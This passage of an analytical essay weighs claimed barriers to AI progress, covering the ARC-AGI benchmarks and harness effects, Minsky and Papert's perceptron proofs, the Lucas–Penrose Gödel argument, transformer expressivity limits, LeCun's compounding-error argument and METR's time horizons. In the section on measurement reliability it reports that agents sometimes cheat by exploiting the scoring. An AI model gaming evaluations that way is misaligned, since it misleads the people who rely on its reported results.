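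A claim about deployment could therefore be stated in terms of a rate. Each time a company enters a new city, it could publish how many times its cars need help per 100,000 miles in the first month there, alongside the same rate for cities where it has driven for years. If the gap between the two rates stays large from one new city to the next, the sceptics are right that experience carries over poorly, but if it shrinks towards zero, they are wrong, even if strange incidents still make the news.

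### From new combinations to new kinds of task

At the time of SCAN, in 2017, the central question was whether a neural network could combine familiar parts in new ways. Sceptics now put more weight on whether it can handle a new kind of task, with the ARC puzzles as the usual example. Lake and Baroni openly retired their claim, and Chollet had asked for new tasks in 2019, before LLMs could do much with new combinations, so sceptics did not simply change the test once models passed it. Marcus still makes the claim about combinations, using longer and stranger ones than Alexander's.

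The newer claim is harder to test, because people disagree about which tasks are new. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, an optimist could call the proof a success far outside the training data, while a sceptic could call it a new combination of known techniques.

To get around this, a third party could invent the tasks and supply the examples. After a model's release, it could write 30 sets of rules, such as the tax code of an imaginary country, each with a short manual and ten solved problems. The solved problems would stand in for P. For each set, 20 questions would resemble the solved problems, and another 20 would differ in ways agreed beforehand. Some would combine rules that the solved problems never combine, some would take three times as many steps, and some would pose a new kind of problem, such as working out a person's income from their tax bill. University graduates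 would study the same manuals and answer the same questions.

The claim would be that before the end of 2027, every LLM that scores at least 90% on the familiar questions will lose at least ten percentage points more than the graduates on the changed ones. The 90% threshold excludes models that score too low on the familiar questions to drop much further. With 600 questions of each type and scores of around 90%, the margin of error on the comparison would be about five points, or somewhat more because questions about the same rules are not independent. A single model that lost no more than the graduates would refute the claim. The best models of December 2026 might well do that, so a sceptic who expects them to fail only on the road or in a kitchen should name that as Q instead.

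## The claim that machines cannot adapt to unfamiliar puzzles

People who argue about whether a problem was new to a machine usually haven't seen its training data. Chollet tried to avoid such arguments with puzzles that need almost no knowledge and that each follow a different rule. He released them in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

Chollet argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can write in the rules or give the system enough practice. IBM's engineers built knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, and OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play, but neither system could do anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks its developers had not prepared it for.

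### The parts of the formula

For one task, a simplified version of his formula is

intelligence shown = value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

- Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training.
- Experience is the information it gets from practising the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution it still has to work out for itself, because practice didn't cover it.

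The full formula averages this over many tasks and many possible courses of practice.

Suppose programs A and B become equally good at a new card game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If A needs 90 units of practice and B needs 990, A's result is ten times as high as B's, because A used a total of 100 units and B used 1,000. If the test only repeats hands from practice, the generalisation difficulty is zero, so both results are zero however well the programs play.

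Nobody can calculate a system's intelligence this way, because Chollet defines the quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method can find those. His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are a practical substitute. They limit experience to a few examples and require no knowledge beyond what nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like.

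One of the published puzzles uses nine-by-nine grids that are mostly black. Each example shows a grid before and after a change. In the changed grid, every red square has four yellow squares touching its corners, every blue square has four orange squares along its sides, and squares of other colours are unchanged. The solver must then produce the changed version of a new grid, with every square correct. Most people see the rule within seconds. Knowing it doesn't help much with the next puzzle, which might involve completing a symmetrical pattern.

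### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC, a claim of the "not without a new idea" kind. The claim held up well for five years. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse, and four years of bigger models improved their scores only slightly. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

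In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which offers money for open-source systems that solve the puzzles cheaply. They renamed the test ARC-AGI, and people now call the original version ARC-AGI-1. That August, in the talk *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that LLMs could not scale to AGI and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes.

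On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, above the 85% needed for the prize. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle. At the same rate, the more expensive run would have cost roughly $3,400 a puzzle. Chollet estimated that hiring a person would cost about $5 a puzzle.

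Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which humans we compare it with. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But in 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the harder of the two published sets to a large group of online participants, who averaged about 64%.

After o3 did well on his test, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person without training would score over 95%.

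Chollet also argued that o3 supported his view of scaling, because no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same score. This is fair about pretraining. But an OpenAI researcher described the o-series models as simply LLMs trained with reinforcement learning. If that is right, o3 counts against the claim that LLMs cannot adapt to new puzzles, but not against the narrower claim that they need more than pretraining. Chollet later made the narrower claim himself, writing in the abstract of a late 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025).

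### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder to find by searching. In some puzzles several rules interact, and in others the solver has to infer what a small shape symbolises. ARC Prize claimed that more scaling would not be enough to solve it and that new ideas were needed.

The average person scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The human result is often given as 100% because ARC Prize had two to ten members of the public attempt each puzzle and kept only those that at least two people solved. LLMs without reasoning training scored 0%, and the released version of o3 scored about 3%, so Chollet's prediction was right by a wide margin.

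The best entry in the 2025 contest, from the team NVARC, scored 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize announced the result with the words "New ideas still needed". Systems with bigger budgets were already scoring much higher. IntuitionLabs reports that a system from the company Poetiq reached 54% in December 2025 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 69–75%.

Cheap systems caught up within a year. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% in the contest whose results came out on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, which EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize win. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. It is more than 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3, so absorbing the internet's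 text can't explain its score.

A system's high score could come from practice on similar puzzles. Chollet attributed the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores partly to big labs targeting the test directly. By his own argument, skill gained that way would not show that a system can adapt to unfamiliar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the earlier grid puzzles with simple video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to experiment to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. The barrier ARC Prize had in mind was that machines could not explore, set their own goals and plan in an unfamiliar world as efficiently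 as people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve every game in the test. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%. R&D World reports that the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

Those low scores understate what the models could do, because the score measures efficiency as well as success. Critics quoted in *ARC-AGI-3*, a forum discussion started by the user lairv, explained that the score for each level is the number of actions in a good human attempt divided by the number the machine used, then squared. If the person took 10 actions and the machine took 100, the machine gets 1% for a level it completed. The human attempt was the second-best by a first-time player, so most people would not score 100% either. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the published games.

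Counting actions fits Chollet's definition, since actions are the experience a player uses in the game. But the count leaves out practice the developer gave the model beforehand, a familiar problem in measuring sample efficiency.

In February, Chollet expected models to master the new test in about a year, according to a comment quoted in a discussion with the user intenex. He added that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted it. Models mastered the test less than seven months after his forecast.

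### What the model may remember

By July 2026 the best score was 7.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff found this puzzling because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed the low score to the harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

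ARC Prize's standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaced a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

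Some reports overstated the harness's effect. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared 38.3% with 7.8% and credited the harness with a fivefold gain. But the 7.8% came from the semi-private set, a different group of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. When both scores came from the same games, the gain was a little under threefold.

A harness can direct how a model investigates as well as restore its memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened, and plan with it. Sol reached 95.35% on the published games this way, after their system used more reasoning to replay the games that had gone badly and kept the better score. OpenAI's two settings do not direct the model's investigation, so it is less clear how much of Zeng and colleagues' result is due to the model.

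GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and this time ARC Prize ran both kinds of harness itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction, at a cost of about $19,000. In an adapter run at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

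| Model, on unpublished games | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The estimate for Sol comes from OpenAI's scorecard, as quoted in a forum discussion of *GPT-6 Astra* started by the user kibae. Faisal reports the December results, including 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score with the standard harness.

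### Which score tests the claim

OpenAI used the higher number in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company welcomed people to the "AGI era".

The case for the lower number is that every company's model gets the same simple interface, so a difference in score comes from the models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, notes that news reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Because the adapter's saved reasoning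 is hidden, outsiders can't inspect what the model carried from one move to the next.

The argument for the higher number is that human players remember their thoughts between moves, and the products people use also retain earlier reasoning. Neither of OpenAI's settings contains information about the games. A harness that discards reasoning puts models trained to rely on it at a disadvantage.

ARC Prize now publishes both numbers and explains that they are relevant to different questions. The 99.9% is the better evidence on the claim that machines cannot adapt to unfamiliar games, because that claim covers any machine, and it is reasonable for a machine to have a general-purpose memory. A comparison of Astra with Sol should use scores from the same harness. Both pairs in the table show a very large improvement from Sol to Astra.

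There is no sign that OpenAI trained on the hidden games, though its servers may already have received them when ARC Prize tested earlier models. The 2026 contest is a useful check because its winning systems can run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. That is well below Astra's result, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed, but it is far above any machine's score in July without a specially built harness.

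It is harder to tell whether Astra improved at adapting in general or mainly at games like these. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports conflicting results from two broad indexes. Astra ranked clearly ahead of every other model on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 61 points, the same as Sol, and it did worse than Sol on some tasks, including reasoning over long documents. If OpenAI had practised for one test, we might expect an eightfold rise on that test and no change on a broad index. But the Artificial Analysis index mostly covers knowledge, coding and reading, where being better at exploring unknown worlds might not help much.

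### Marcus and the symbols

Astra wrote its symbolic notes on the games in a shorthand it invented. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the length of each mechanism, then matched each operation to a control.

Marcus felt vindicated by these notes but was more cautious about what else Astra showed. He called the robustness of this ability "THE key question", expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. He also denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, despite the benchmark's name.

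His case for symbolic models contains two claims. The first is that a machine needs explicit symbolic models to cope with unfamiliar situations. Astra's notes support this, as does the success of Zeng and colleagues' harness, which requires such models. The second is that neural networks will not cope with unfamiliar situations unless engineers build in the symbolic machinery. Astra is evidence against this second claim if it is a neural network that learned in training to write these notes, but OpenAI has not published enough about its design to establish whether it is.

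Astra may also have found the solution some other way and merely described it in the notes. Researchers could check by changing one rule in the notes between moves, much as Li and colleagues altered their Othello model's internal representation of the board. If Astra then followed the false rule, it would be using the notes to choose its moves.

### Did the goalposts move?

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 20 months in the contest, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. Each time a system succeeded, the organisers said it was not AGI and released, or promised, a harder test. To critics, this looks like the pattern Alexander described, in which sceptics keep finding slightly less trivial things that machines cannot do.

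The timing of the revisions mostly supports ARC Prize. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same post as o3's result, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), where Chollet predicted that o3 would do badly on the new test. It released preview games for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when the best systems were still failing ARC-AGI-2. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change when machines close part of that gap. By Lakatos's standards the revisions were fair, because each came with a new prediction made before the result was known.

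In a December 2024 post, ARC Prize promised to keep its Grand Prize open until a cheap, open-source system scored 85%. No such system had reached that score on ARC-AGI-1 when the contest switched to the harder ARC-AGI-2, but the same post had announced the switch, so contestants knew about it in advance.

Another weakness of the method is that ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, which almost guarantees a very low first score. When models that had done well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, this showed that a gap existed somewhere, but not that it was large or would last. The time AI takes to do well on each version is more informative, and by that measure the gap has been getting harder to find.

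Chollet suggested an end point for the series in December 2024, writing that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a better commitment than any single test, provided ARC Prize also reports how long its designers have to search for such tasks.

Chollet has also changed his forecast for AGI. In August 2025 he said he had shortened it from about ten years away to five, because reasoning models had shown a real ability to adapt to new problems. In early 2026, with ARC-AGI-2 scores climbing fast, he still expected AGI around 2030. Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra's result he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought the date forward again, but it doesn't give the new year. Knoop was more reserved about Astra itself, and Constantin quotes him as writing that "we lack evidence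 to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas on demand. If ordinary people can't solve the new tasks within an hour or so, a machine's failure at them won't be evidence of the gap that the first three versions measured.

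## Barriers argued from theorems and mechanisms

ARC Prize finds its gaps by trial and error. Other barrier claims start from a proof or a causal mechanism, which gives a reason why a certain kind of machine must fail.

A proof that machines of some kind cannot do a task has to define both the machines and the task, which vaguer claims often leave undefined. A mechanism can also predict how fast performance will fall as a task gets harder. But a proof is about a mathematical object, so it limits real machines only while they resemble that object in the ways that matter. Armstrong and colleagues point out that identifying the assumption linking the proof to the machine shows whose expertise is relevant. A logician can check the proof, but an engineer may be a better judge of whether next year's machines will meet its conditions.

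### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a simple kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. The smallest version is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Training can change the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold.

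Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. To compute it, the unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so training cannot help.

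The machines in the book were larger. Each had a layer of fixed detectors, which took input from parts of an image, and one trainable unit that weighted their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black points in an image is odd only if at least one detector takes input from every point. This task is called the parity problem, and exclusive-or is the case with two points.

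Rearranging the points does not change the parity, so we can average the machine's weighted total over all rearrangements. If no detector looks at more than k points, this average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black points. The polynomial must be above the threshold when that number is odd and not above it when it is even, so it must cross the threshold n times between 0 and n. Only a polynomial of degree n or more can do that, so k must be at least n. At least one detector therefore has to look at the whole image, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local judgements.

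A second layer of units removes the limit. The first unit fires if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute such functions, but nobody had a good way to train them. They called it an important research problem to test "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

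That judgement was a conjecture, and it turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Their networks learned exclusive-or and small parity problems. In a new edition two years later, Minsky and Papert objected that success on small problems was little evidence of success on large ones. The objection was reasonable at the time, but multilayer networks have since learned to recognise photographs and write essays.

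Parity is still hard to learn. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the usual training methods get almost no useful signal when a network has to learn the parity of an unknown subset of many inputs. The theorem was correct, but it was a poor guide to the tasks people wanted machines to do.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Minsky and Papert's theorem covers one design. The argument that Lucas published in 1961, and that the physicist Roger Penrose revived in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), would cover every computer if it worked. In outline:

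1. A computer that proves mathematical statements is equivalent to a formal system F, a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems.
2. F has a Gödel sentence G, which amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.
3. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
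4. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, whichever system F is.

Penrose concluded that the brain does something no computer can do, and he looked for an explanation in undiscovered physics.

The second step is Gödel's theorem, which is sound, but the third step is weak. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could know that about a program as large and complex as a modern AI system.

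Lucas's hidden assumption, that a real program behaves like an idealised reasoner, also fails because real programs can tolerate contradictions. In standard logic, a single contradiction lets a system prove anything, but LLMs contradict themselves and keep working. Armstrong and colleagues note that people are also inconsistent without their reasoning collapsing. Turing had anticipated this reply in a 1947 lecture, where he said that a machine could not be both infallible and intelligent, and that the theorems put no limit on a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

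The weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, has done badly so far. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, and in 2013 Lawrence Paulson used a proof assistant to check both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Self-reference did cause trouble in a theoretical design that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the same year. Their agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms. LLMs don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so this problem has not held them back.

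Matched questions could test the prediction for anyone who still believes it. For example, a model could be asked how many words its next answer will contain and how many words someone else's answer contains. If switching to the self-referential questions reduced the model's accuracy far more than people's, the result would give the intuition some support but fall far short of ruling out AI.

Penrose's broader intuition was that computers cannot have mathematical insight. Mowshowitz's 2026 article describes Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is strong evidence against that intuition even though Alpöge guided Claude. The proof has no bearing on Gödel's theorem.

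### Answering in one pass

In their 2023 paper *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit that applies much more directly to current AI. The limit concerns a transformer that answers in one pass, without writing any intermediate steps first.

These results assume that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that its arithmetic precision grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. A shallow circuit of threshold units, much like those in *Perceptrons*, can do the arithmetic of one layer, so a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of all the layers, however long the question is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of units grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers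 that write no intermediate steps inside this class.

Parity is in TC⁰ because two layers of threshold units can compute it. Now suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups n times, and asks where the ball is. This problem is probably outside TC⁰, since that follows from a standard conjecture about circuits, although the same problem with four cups is in TC⁰. The prediction is that any transformer answering in one pass will fail on the five-cup problem once the list of swaps is long enough.

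The transformer's fixed depth lets developers train it on many processors at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested a "parallelism tradeoff", in which any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

Writing out steps removes the limit, because the model can write down where the ball is after each swap and the next step only has to update that position. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) as showing that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, using the written tokens to record the machine's state and tape.

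Experiments agree with the theory. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a problem like the shell game. Shallow ones did badly when they had to answer immediately and very well when they wrote out the steps.

The theorem would be a barrier to LLMs only if they had to answer in one pass, and developers had already dropped that restriction. Researchers were getting models to write out their working by 2021, and reasoning models now do so routinely. Even for a single pass, the theorem doesn't give the number of swaps at which a particular model will fail. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a million swaps need only about 20 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a model can solve problems of this kind if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A model with a hundred layers might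 therefore have enough to track any shell game that people would actually play.

The positive results need the same caution. A proof that some set of weights can solve a problem does not guarantee that training will find those weights. The barrier is now the time and computing power that the steps require, and researchers have begun to prove how many steps a transformer needs for particular problems. Each extra step also adds another chance of error.

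### Compounding errors

In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that this last problem dooms LLMs. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that errors are independent, and that no later token can repair the damage. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − ε)^n.

LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. The derivation is correct, and it implies that if ε is 1%, a 100-step answer is right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step answer about 0.004% of the time.

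If the system catches and repairs 99% of its errors, perhaps by running a program and reading the error message, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error.

| Steps | Success if it catches no errors | Success if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

Success still falls exponentially, but a hundred times more slowly. If the system catches a share c of its errors, its chance of success drops to one half after about 0.69/(ε(1 − c)) steps, which is 69 steps with no correction and about 6,900 with 99% correction. The formula sets no upper limit on the number of steps, so someone arguing for a barrier must also explain why ε cannot keep falling or c cannot keep rising.

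LeCun told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that independence was a very strong assumption. The assumption that errors are permanent matters more, though, because a model can often go back and change a wrong line.

### METR's time horizons

The best data for testing the argument come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

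probability of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b),

where T is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

The first three estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks. The fourth comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) credits the last to The Information.

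| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR estimates that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the latest trend.

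These figures refute any version of LeCun's argument in which the rate of lasting errors is a fixed property of LLMs. If we assume that the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, a system with GPT-4's error rate would complete a five-hour task less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. Opus 4.5 completed about half of such tasks. It still produces one token at a time, although developers now train such models by reinforcement learning and let them use tools. LeCun could call these changes a redesign, but he would need to have said beforehand what counts as one.

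Three other findings suggest that even for a single model, lasting errors do not occur at a constant rate.

A constant failure rate would make the 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 report put these horizons at about 12 hours and 1.5 hours for the best public models, a ratio of eight. Both estimates have wide intervals, so this ratio alone is weak evidence against a constant rate, but Metavert finds ratios between roughly four and ten across the recent models it lists.

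METR has a much stronger finding about GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips at a constant rate, six attempts at such a task would all have the same result only about 3% to 7% of the time. GPT-5's failures must therefore depend heavily on the task, which suggests that it lacked some necessary skill or information.

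Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, difficulty hardly changed between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. If the error rate were constant, a model that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21% of 30-minute ones (0.9^15). Fithian also concludes that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal steps on METR's chart do not represent equal amounts of progress.

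### How far to trust the measurements

METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours from the 228-task suite are unreliable. Only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of the 31. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates.

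Agents also sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR checks for cheating and corrects the affected results, but it may not catch every case.

The growth of the horizon matters more than its exact length for testing LeCun's argument. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

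METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would be the most relevant number for anyone who needs a dependable agent. An agent with a 50% horizon of a week could still often fail hour-long tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The tasks also make errors unusually easy to correct, because each has a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. The people METR timed were new to the project, and newcomers take longer than someone who knows it well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

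The update added some tasks that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

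OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees set them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons that Naam estimated from METR's chart and the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes and nine minutes respectively. These gaps don't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the tasks differ so much and some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. But they are a good reason not to treat a week on METR's chart as a week of ordinary office work.

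One possible explanation follows from the compounding-error formula. If an agent catches 99% of its errors when it can run tests but only 67% when it can't, its horizon will be 33 times shorter without tests. Missing context and unclear instructions could produce the same gap, so testing this explanation requires measuring the catch rate directly.

### Finding the assumption that failed

The Duhem–Quine problem is easier to manage when a prediction comes from a valid derivation. If the prediction fails, the error must lie in one of the assumptions that connect the mathematics to the machine, and a careful author has listed those. Researchers could therefore look to training methods when the prediction in *Perceptrons* failed, and to error correction when LeCun's did. But Hofstadter's forecast about chess assumed that chess requires general intelligence, which nobody could check until a machine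 had won.

LeCun's supporters could use this to replace his argument with a better one. They might accept that LLM agents recover from errors when a computer can check the work, but claim that the agents rarely recover otherwise. To test this, a third party could collect 200 half-finished pieces of work, such as market analyses and research plans, each containing one serious mistake that the agent's own model had made in an earlier attempt. The agent would finish each piece without being told that it contained a mistake, and experts would judge whether the mistake remained. Professionals would finish the same pieces for comparison.

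The claim could be that before the end of 2028, no LLM agent will correct as large a share of the mistakes as the professionals do, given the same time limit and up to $100 of computing per piece. With 200 pieces and a correction rate near 90%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the two sides should agree in advance to treat any smaller difference as a draw.

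## The claims that machines cannot do original research or learn on the job

An agent that corrected all its mistakes could still be of limited use if it never had a new idea, or if it were no better at a job after six months than on the first day. People have probably named these two barriers more often than any others since 2023.

### Originality before 2026

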